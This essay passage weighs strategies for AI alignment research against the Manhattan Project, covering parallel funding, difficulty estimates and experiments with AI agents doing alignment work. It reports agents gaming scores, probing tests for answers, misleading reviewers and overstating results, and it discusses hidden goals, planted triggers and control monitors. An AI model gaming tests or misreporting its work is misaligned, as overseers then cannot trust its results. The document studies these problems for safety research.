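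In 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders moved people between methods, added a method and combined methods that had been rivals. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that earlier writers overlooked this when they described parallel development as a race in which managers eventually pick one winner. He says that managing a project this way requires someone who understands all the methods and has the authority to change course. His evidence is a single project, famous because it succeeded, so it shows what such managers can do but not how often they succeed.

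The uranium methods were easy to combine because each took in uranium and produced slightly more enriched uranium. Alignment methods, however, can interfere with one another. Developers might want to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and also train the model not to cheat, but in Google's faulty run the training made the reasoning unreliable as evidence. A manager would have to test such methods together as well as separately.

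### When a second prototype saves money

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, analysed parallel development in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) and a better-known 1961 article. He concluded that it makes most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which method is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

Scherer sets out Nelson's main example, a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish one of the good designs, if there are any. Nelson also supposed that each month of delay costs $1 million.

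| Prototypes built at once | Expected development cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

A second prototype saves more than it costs, because it often keeps the air force from finishing a poor design. When the cost of delay is included, three prototypes are best, and each one after that costs more than it saves.

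Scherer objects that Nelson ignored the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. Building three prototypes at once is therefore worth the extra money only if saving a month is worth more than about $540,000. Groves, who thought time mattered more than money, would have built all three at once. People who expect dangerous AI soon have a similar reason to value time over money.

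Nelson's example also assumes that a prototype always shows whether its design is good. This assumption is much more doubtful for alignment than the one about cost.

### An illustrative example: five methods and an imperfect test

As an invented example, suppose a programme funds five alignment methods, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that all five fail is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 67 per cent.

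The programme still has to identify the method that works. Suppose its test passes 90 per cent of working methods but also 30 per cent of faulty ones, and managers adopt the first method to pass.

1. The chance that a method works and passes is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.
2. The chance that it is faulty and passes is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
3. Its total chance of passing is therefore 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42.
4. If it passes, the chance that it works is 0.18 ÷ 0.42 = 0.43.
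5. The chance that at least one of the five passes is 1 − 0.58^5 = 0.93.
6. The chance of adopting a working method is 0.93 × 0.43 = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

| Methods funded | At least one works | Programme adopts a working method | Programme adopts a faulty method | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% | 53% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 43% | 57% | Under 1% |

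Funding more methods makes it almost certain that at least one will pass, but a method that passes still has only a 43 per cent chance of working. The programme's chance of success therefore cannot exceed 43 per cent, however many methods it funds. Meanwhile, the chance of adopting a faulty method more than doubles. Adopting a faulty method could be worse than finding none if a company would build a dangerous system only once it had a method it trusted.

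A better test helps more than extra methods do. If the test passed only 5 per cent of faulty methods, a programme with five methods would adopt a working one 58 per cent of the time and a faulty one 13 per cent. The Manhattan Project could hardly have adopted a faulty implosion bomb after a full test, because a faulty bomb would not have produced a nuclear explosion of the expected size.

### When the methods share a flaw

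In the example, the methods fail independently, but alignment methods may share an assumption. Suppose all five can work only if the faults that researchers plant in models resemble the faults that arise naturally, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they do. If they do, each method has a 40 per cent chance of working. Each method still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 67 to 46 per cent (0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5)), and adding more such methods cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

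With the same imperfect test, the chance of adopting a working method falls from 40 to 33 per cent. If the assumption is false, there is still an 83 per cent chance that at least one of the five faulty methods passes (1 − 0.7^5). The risk could be higher if the test relied on the same assumption, since all five might then pass together. Before funding a sixth method of this kind, a manager would do better to check the assumption or fund a method that does not need it.

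The bomb project's two materials had different weaknesses. Physicists understood uranium-235 fairly well but found it hard to separate, whereas they knew almost nothing about plutonium, which was easier to separate. The discovery about plutonium-240 therefore did not affect the uranium gun-type bomb, which the United States used on Hiroshima.

Researchers left to compete may not vary their approaches so well. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare the projects two rival teams would choose with those that would be best for society. Society gains from a second team mainly when it succeeds where the first fails, so it benefits when the teams try different things. But each team also gains by beating a rival that would have succeeded anyway. This gives it less reason than society has to spend extra on a different approach, so the teams choose projects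 that are too similar. The model is simple and assumes the winner takes the whole reward, but scientists do compete to publish first. A central funder could correct for this similarity by paying more for unusual approaches.

### What a portfolio funder supports now

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, is one of the clearest current examples of an alignment portfolio. It launched in July 2025 with £27 million for its first round, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each.

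The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out the fund's two goals, which are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that do not try. Work on the first goal is a backup for the second, much as the implosion group's work was a backup for the gun-type bomb.

Three of the projects show how varied the portfolio is. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. A group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules, incentives and control over what a system remembers could shape its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on a training procedure whose results follow a known probability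 distribution, so that developers can better predict what kind of model they will get.

These projects could easily fail for different reasons, which is what a portfolio needs. But the institute's listed criteria for the first selection were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, none of which covers whether a proposal shares a weakness with others. The institute's researchers advise the teams, but unlike Groves, they cannot move half of one university's staff to another's project when a result comes in. The institute had planned a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

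Other funders back other approaches. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, supports formal verification through its Safeguarded AI programme (ARIA, *Funded projects*). Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system stays within stated limits.

### Which results could eliminate an approach

A parallel strategy saves money only if managers can stop approaches that are not working. The table lists five broad approaches to alignment and, for each, a result that would count heavily against it.

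| Approach | What researchers are trying to do | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted oversight | Help people judge work they could not judge alone, for example by having two AI systems debate it | Judges often side with the more skilful system when it defends a false answer |
| Interpretability | Work out a model's aims from its internal numbers | The tools miss aims that another team has planted |
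| AI control | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do, using monitoring and restricted access | A model told to cause harm often gets past the safeguards |
| Formal verification | Prove that a system stays within stated limits | Nobody can state useful limits for a realistic task |
| Non-agentic AI | Build systems that explain and predict but have no aims of their own | The system starts pursuing aims when people connect it to tools |

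Researchers could look for most of these results now. A failure on a current model is usually more informative than a success, because a method that cannot find a crude planted goal is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. But managers could reject a good method too early, as the bomb project may have done with the centrifuge. Debate, for example, might fail today because the systems argue badly, but work better once they improve.

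The Manhattan Project abandoned the plutonium gun after a measurement showed that no practical gun would be fast enough, however well engineers built it. An alignment programme should look early for similar limits, such as evidence that a model can change its behaviour without changing the internal numbers that a tool measures. Each team could say in advance what result would make it stop, and a different team could run the test. Some approaches would still be hard to eliminate. A theorist who hopes to understand agency in general may have nothing to test for years, so stopping that work would require a judgement about its prospects.

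### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the field is mostly pursuing the wrong methods. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, written in late 2024, he compares it to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He argues that researchers choose problems they can make progress on rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

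Wentworth explains how this could happen even if everyone means well. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it knows, even when its sensors give a false picture. She learns why this is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Bob spends the same months on AI debate and gets some small results. Funders can see Bob's results but cannot easily measure whether they will help to control a superintelligence, so they keep funding him. After many such decisions, most of the field is doing what Bob does. Wentworth adds that newcomers tend to flinch from the hardest problems, and he wants to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD.

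The story of Alice and Bob explains how funding could drift towards easy problems, but it does not establish that those problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth says at the outset that he assumes the field is looking in the wrong place, and he refers readers to other essays for the evidence. If he is right, more money for the present portfolio would mostly fund more methods with the same flaw.

The strong reply from researchers who experiment on present models is that they get feedback. By experimenting on a model with a planted trigger, Hubinger and colleagues learned things that argument alone could not have settled. A theorist working on superintelligence may spend years on a mistake that no experiment exposes. Bob's small results might also matter, and if they do not, somebody can find that out by testing them on a better model.

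The plutonium samples support both sides. Physicists measured cyclotron plutonium because they had it, and the result misled them about the reactor plutonium they would later use. They discovered this by measuring the reactor plutonium as soon as it arrived, and Seaborg had already warned them, on theoretical grounds, what might go wrong. Present AI models may be like the cyclotron samples. Researchers should study these models, but they also need theorists to suggest how later ones might differ, and they need to repeat the important tests on each new generation. A funder could also pay Alice to write down exactly where she got stuck, so that her months of work help someone else.

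### How much the bomb's designers already knew

A more basic objection is that the Manhattan Project could try several methods because the science behind them was already sound. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that it drew on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and that "very little nuclear physics had to be done" during the project. The task was also well defined, and after the desert test everyone involved knew they had succeeded. By contrast, they say, nobody understands the principles behind intelligence, and there is no agreement on how to recognise a general AI. They consider a crash programme much riskier when the principles behind it are unknown or still changing.

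They also point to the concentration of refugee scientists in the United States, the large budget and the fear of a Nazi bomb. They wrote in 2019 about building AI, whereas Friederich and Dung's objection to the "Manhattan project framing" concerns alignment. But their first two points apply at least as well to alignment, which has neither an agreed theory nor an agreed test of success.

The bomb project was less settled than their account suggests. Lenfle quotes a 1945 official report that described many of the plutonium research topics in 1943 as "whole fields of investigation". Groves did not know within a factor of ten how much material he needed, and implosion required areas of physics that Los Alamos barely knew. The physicists understood why a bomb should work, but they lacked many of the numbers and much of the engineering needed to build one.

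Events since 2019 have also weakened the claim that heavy spending needs well-understood principles. Companies have built far more capable AI systems without a theory of intelligence, largely by training bigger models and keeping the methods that scored better. This was possible because they could usually tell whether a new model was better at writing software or solving mathematical problems. Alignment researchers might also manage without a full theory, but they would need tests at least as trustworthy as these, and they do not yet have them.

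Martin and Halina do see one close resemblance. Many of the bomb's creators foresaw an arms race, and some urged the government not to use the weapon in war, but they had little influence over that decision. Alignment researchers could likewise find a method that works and have no say in whether anyone uses it.

### What would have to exist first

In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk (2022) imagines a programme to build general AI safely and works backwards to what it would need. The imagined programme has a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists. The scientists agree that somebody will soon build general AI anyway, and that it could destroy humanity unless its builders know how to make it safe. They also have a fairly small set of concepts and tools that gives them a broad roadmap. Van Merwijk does not argue that such a project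 is likely or desirable.

He thought two of these conditions were missing in 2022. Too few leading scientists shared an understanding of the problem, so even a very large budget would not have attracted enough of them or kept them working on the same thing. There was also no roadmap, and he doubted that 40 outstanding, well-funded scientists could solve the problem within a few years without one. He therefore recommended work that makes the danger clearer and more specific, along with work that narrows down the possible ways of building a safe system.

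A commenter on his post, sanxiyn, says the bomb was a much more definite problem than alignment. Once physicists knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast they could separate it, they could estimate the date by division. The gun-type uranium bomb needed no full test before its use, and sanxiyn regards plutonium and implosion as gambles to save time. This simplifies the history, but alignment research has no comparable calculation, because nobody can name two measurements that a manager could use to estimate when it will finish.

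The first condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2022. More than 800 teams applied to the Alignment Project, and some AI companies now say publicly that their next models need better alignment. But the field still lacks a roadmap. The Alignment Project's 60 projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. That range is sensible while nobody knows where the answer will come from, but the field is still far from having a small set of agreed tools. An expert quoted on the AI Security Institute's website says that making alignment's objectives concrete will still take a great deal of research.

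A funder can pay for parallel research before it has a roadmap, since that research may help to find one. But Nelson recommended parallel work for the early stages, when each attempt is cheap. Groves went straight to full-scale plants, which he could do because a plant's failure to produce enriched uranium would soon be obvious. Until alignment has tests that reliable, a programme would do better to fund many small attempts, along with people trying to prove them wrong, than to fund full-scale projects.

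## Whether more people, money or AI researchers would solve alignment

When the Manhattan Project's uranium plants fell short in 1944, Groves had a contractor build a different kind of plant in 90 days. Crash programmes often respond to slow progress by adding people, money or machines, and AI systems that can do research may make labour the easiest of these to add. Whether adding labour would solve alignment depends on how much work remains and whether the extra workers could do it.

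### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew his scale of alignment difficulty as a graph with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is, roughly, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Computer scientists have been trying to settle it since 1971.

The scale's labels are ambiguous. One reader, commenting on the forum essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, took the scale to measure total effort, in which case person-hours could more or less replace the labels. But each label might also describe a kind of problem, such as one that engineers can solve by trial and error.

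Comparing alignment to Apollo is almost encouraging if the comparison refers to the amount of work, because a government has paid for that much work before. But if alignment is the same kind of problem as P versus NP, a government could hire a workforce as large as Apollo's and get no closer to a solution, because hardly anyone would know what to do.

### Counting person-years

A 2026 post on an alignment forum used language models, mostly versions of Claude and ChatGPT, to estimate how much labour each problem had taken.

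| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP | 3,000 to 6,000 so far | Since 1971 |
| AI alignment and safety | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | Since 2001 |

These figures are very rough. One of ChatGPT's ranges for alignment was 12,000 to 26,000, while one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700, mostly because they added different amounts to a strict count of full-time safety researchers. The rows also cover different groups, since the steam-engine figure includes only people who worked mainly on safety, such as boiler inspectors, while the rocketry figure includes everyone.

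The Apollo estimate is 3.2 to 3.6 million person-years for NASA's crewed programmes between 1958 and 1972. That averages at most 240,000 people a year, which is plausible for a workforce that peaked at about 400,000.

Olah's scale ranks P versus NP as harder than steam-engine safety, though it has taken less labour, so the scale cannot simply measure person-years. The writer concludes that for problems harder than Apollo, the scale measures how much they need a new way of thinking, which is hard to buy.

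According to the estimates, steam-engine safety had received about 10,000 person-years of work by the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry had received a similar amount by about 1950, when American engineers had test-fired most of the V-2 rockets they had captured from Germany and were starting to design a better one. The writer thinks alignment is less advanced than steam safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry was, which would make it harder than the steam engine and probably easier than Apollo.

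The writer guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done. Given the figures in the table, that puts the total at between 18,000 and 270,000 person-years, and even the higher number is less than a tenth of the rocketry figure. The writer still expects the work to finish too late, and wants to more than double the field's growth rate and gain extra time if possible.

People who think alignment is close to P versus NP in difficulty would reject the calculation. They tend to think that most present work will not apply to superintelligence, and that alignment needs an abstract advance that few people are looking for. If they are right, the share of the work already done could be close to zero. The writer answers that safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another, and that cryptography is an exception because a single hard discovery can solve the problem.

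The writer also doubts that controlling something cleverer than people would require giving it motives too complicated for it to understand. People who know exactly how evolution produced parental love usually still love their children. But the writer admits to having considered donating sperm, which would spread more genes, and never doing it. Natural selection gave people some drives that help spread their genes, but not a general wish to spread them, and training could fall short in the same way.

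### Why the work so far may have been the easy part

Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that alignment could still prove as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

Hubinger divides alignment into two problems. "Outer alignment" is supervising a system more intelligent than its supervisors. He says developers have not really faced this yet, because people can still understand what a model did by reading a record of it. "Inner alignment" is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. He says developers have faced this problem, but only in cases where the bad reasons were easy to find.

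In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways inner alignment might fail and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem. He estimated 5 to 10 per cent for pretraining alone producing a misaligned model, and has since lowered this to 1 to 5 per cent. He estimated 10 to 15 per cent for later training accidentally favouring a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 per cent for training on long tasks in the real world. He still worries most about this last danger. Developers had done little training of that kind when he wrote.

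His argument about characters explains why past success might mislead. A language model can imitate many characters, and training strengthens those that score well. A weak model cannot convincingly play a superintelligence, so training tends to favour simpler characters, including the villains of science fiction, who are easy to spot. A stronger model could score well by behaving as it expects a real superintelligence to behave. If it imitated a misaligned one, it might hide its aims much better than those villains do.

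Hubinger and the forum writer do not flatly contradict each other, since someone can see a serious chance that alignment is as hard as Apollo and still guess that it is easier. They disagree about how much the progress so far counts. If developers have mostly fixed crude failures, an estimate that alignment is 10 or 20 per cent done may include much of the easy work and very little of the hard work.

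### A steam engine without brakes

Even if alignment is relatively easy, more resources might not be enough to solve it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues this from the history of the engine. Thomas Savery patented a steam-driven pump in 1698. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes and is said to have crashed it into a wall. Seventy years of work on steam pumps had given nobody a reason to think about brakes, because the pumps were stationary.

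After his vehicle crashed, Cugnot could have added brakes. The essay asks the reader to imagine building it when any mistake would be fatal. A developer might align a model that is almost dangerous, then build a superintelligent one on which the same methods fail. A little experimenting would show how to fix them, but the new model escapes first. Or a company might know how to align its model but skip the work because a competitor is close behind.

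This is MIRI's objection about lethal mistakes, applied to an otherwise easy problem. Some readers replied that the essay had misread the scale. In their view, a steam-engine world is one in which developers do not have to get everything right the first time, because each model is much like the one before and they can test it at a smaller size. One also pointed out that a new fault at the last step might be possible but unlikely.

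That reader has a point, since the essay gives no way to estimate how often methods stop working from one model to the next. But the essay does show that effort and risk are separate questions. A large programme can do more work before a dangerous model exists, and its researchers might even think of the brakes, but it cannot give developers a second attempt after a fatal mistake.

### Work that a computer can check

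The person-year estimates are based on people doing the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

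The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians only had to trust the checker and confirm that the theorem in the file was the one Riemann had proposed. Even if Claude had been careless or deceptive, the checker would have rejected any false step. Alignment researchers can't use a checker this way, because nobody has stated, in terms a computer could test, what it would mean for a powerful model to be safe.

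Progress on some alignment problems can be scored, however. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker model, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. They scored each method by how much it recovers of the gap between the teacher's performance and what the student would achieve if trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent, a method that gets the student to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

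Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23. Nine AI agents, systems that can plan and run their own experiments, recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, far longer than the researchers, and cost about $18,000. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another failed on programming. When the company tried one of the leading methods on a full-sized model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

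At about $22 an hour, effort on Apollo's scale starts to look affordable if an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does. At 2,000 hours each, 3.5 million person-years come to 7 billion hours, which would cost about $154 billion, in the same range as Apollo's own cost in today's money. The actual ratio of agent hours to human hours is unknown and probably varies enormously between kinds of work.

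### An experiment on ten alignment failures

A larger experiment gives the best evidence so far on what this labour can do for alignment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already have tests for. These behaviours included deception, inventing facts, helping with harmful requests, seeking power, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

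The agents worked on one failure at a time, on small models that anyone can download:

1. Four agents read earlier research and wrote a shared survey of it.
2. Five more, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and a table of the best results so far. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate copy of Claude inspected the code. It rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
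4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model was honest in 60 per cent of cases before training and 80 per cent afterwards, it had gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, and the method scored 0.5. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which multiplies them together and takes a root. An agent therefore could not do well by ignoring one of the tests. Scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.28 but a geometric mean of 0.2, and a zero on any test makes the whole score zero.

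The researchers also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The model trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, a system in which an AI auditor invents situations and tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Methods had to leave general ability largely intact, which the team checked with tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The variety of tests mattered, because the result did not generalise when agents worked towards only one test.

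For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on a proposal. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. The conditions favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so luck probably inflated its score. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general ability.

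Starting with a researcher's idea didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that started this way did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own ideas. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published two months later, found that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Its agents had to create tests, whereas those in the earlier experiment already had tests to work towards. Human judgement may matter most in deciding what to measure, which is also the job Chen and colleagues expect people to keep.

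In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's score on a Petri audit to 65 per cent, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72 per cent. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising directly for the audit used to score it, and the unfinished model had already had some alignment training.

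### How the agents cheated

The team looked for cheating in all 1,601 attempts and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, the agent imitated the format of a test in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the cheating produced a method that the paper reports as its best.

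The true rate of cheating may be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

Some agents in the weaker-teacher experiment changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted everything and watched whether the score went up, which told them the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks they found, and the agents got round the fixes. This kind of research is so productive because agents can try repeatedly, but each attempt also gives them another chance to find a flaw in the test.

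### Research without a fixed test

Agents did much worse when they had to find a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent something as good as a recent training technique they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after allowing for the fact that it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not meaningfully improve performance, and Epoch AI put its share of the gain at 2 per cent in its report of 7 October 2026.

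Both models also overstated their results. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would mislead. Sol's report omitted the reruns, and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still didn't match it, which suggests that models struggle to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them.

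The test covers only one technique, and the comparison is demanding because Epoch AI measured the agents against a human project that had worked. Most human projects would probably fail such a test too. But a manager could discount a modest result more easily than a misleading report, which somebody has to check in detail.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment research.

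The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty equipment set-ups without help. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and nearly all of them expected the agents to get stuck. Kirgis et al. still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, some close to the researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Another tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed.

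Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that had beaten researchers' ideas on the ten failures. The two experiments used different software and gave the agents different budgets, so the comparison is loose, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that the agents received a reliable score after every attempt in one experiment and had to judge their own progress in the other. Stronger models released since then may judge better.

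### What happens when nobody can mark the answer

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria that experts can apply, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people make systematic mistakes on others. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has many fuzzy tasks on which people make such mistakes.

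One plan is to have each generation of AI help show that the next is safe. At every step, somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of the risk. Developers can't safely test a dangerous model by releasing it, so they have to infer how it would behave from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models. If the inference is wrong, everyone may believe that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI has sabotaged the work.

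People make such mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI agents to be harder to catch, partly because training rewards work that looks right to reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as saving a test for secret plotting under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name and recognise it as a test.

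Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose ten copies each check a model that has a hidden goal, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about once in 10 million times (0.2^10). If all ten rely on the same faulty tool, the chance is still one in five. A programme that bought thousands of agents might therefore produce many reports that together are little better evidence than one.

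Fixing measurable failures could still help with the rest. Wen and colleagues argue that a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models would let AI make progress on problems whose solutions nobody can mark. Agents could also run routine experiments, leaving people more time for hard judgements. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues noticed many of the real faults, so better reviewers might eventually guide the research. But those reviewers assessed only bad papers, so the study doesn't show whether they would recognise a good one.

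The ten-failure experiment does not settle the question, because its agents had good tests from the start. In its summary released with the results, Anthropic called measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging". Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it. That would shorten the wait between finding a problem and setting agents to work on it, but somebody would still have to notice the problem.

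Researchers could test the carry-over directly by planting a new kind of fault in a model, giving a team of agents no test for it, and asking them only whether the model is safe to use. If the agents found the fault and described it accurately, that would be much better evidence than another high score. If they reported with confidence that the model was fine, developers would learn at little risk that such reports can be wrong.

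### Why Hubinger would not wait for AI researchers

OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to build an automated researcher and have it do much of the remaining work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls a similar plan very good. Developers would do as much as they could themselves, then use their best model on the hard parts. If people can no longer follow what advanced models do, they will need capable AI help to supervise those models. They could also run many AI researchers at once.

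He also thinks people should work on the hard parts now. Automation will probably arrive gradually, so alignment research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems appear. The rejected papers are evidence for this, since the agents could run experiments long before they could judge them. Developers also have to align the automated researcher itself, which may require solving some of the same problems. If nobody has worked on the hard parts, nobody will know what to ask of an automated researcher or how to tell whether it is doing well.

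Hubinger recommends monitoring and restrictions as a second line of defence, to make it difficult for a misaligned model to sabotage research. A developer might then get useful work out of a model it does not fully trust, at least for a while. This is easier when the model is programming than when it is advising on which theory to believe, because bad advice may not break any rule that a monitor could enforce.

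Hubinger still worries that an AI researcher might need longer than a company in a race is willing to wait. The same AI labour also speeds up the race. METR investigated Anthropic and estimated that AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

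Suppose alignment needs four more years at the present pace and dangerous systems are three years away. If AI labour doubles the speed of both alignment and capabilities research, alignment will take two years and the dangerous systems will arrive in eighteen months. Alignment research would have to go more than 2.7 times as fast as it does now to finish first. Chen and colleagues fear that AI labour will instead speed up capabilities research more, because developers can measure capability quickly, whereas some alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

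Money could change that balance if it paid for agents and computing power used only for alignment. A programme could put most of the agents to work at once on failures that already have good tests. For other failures, people would have to develop the tests first, and the 28 researchers' fee of $150 an hour is a rough guide to how much more that work would cost.
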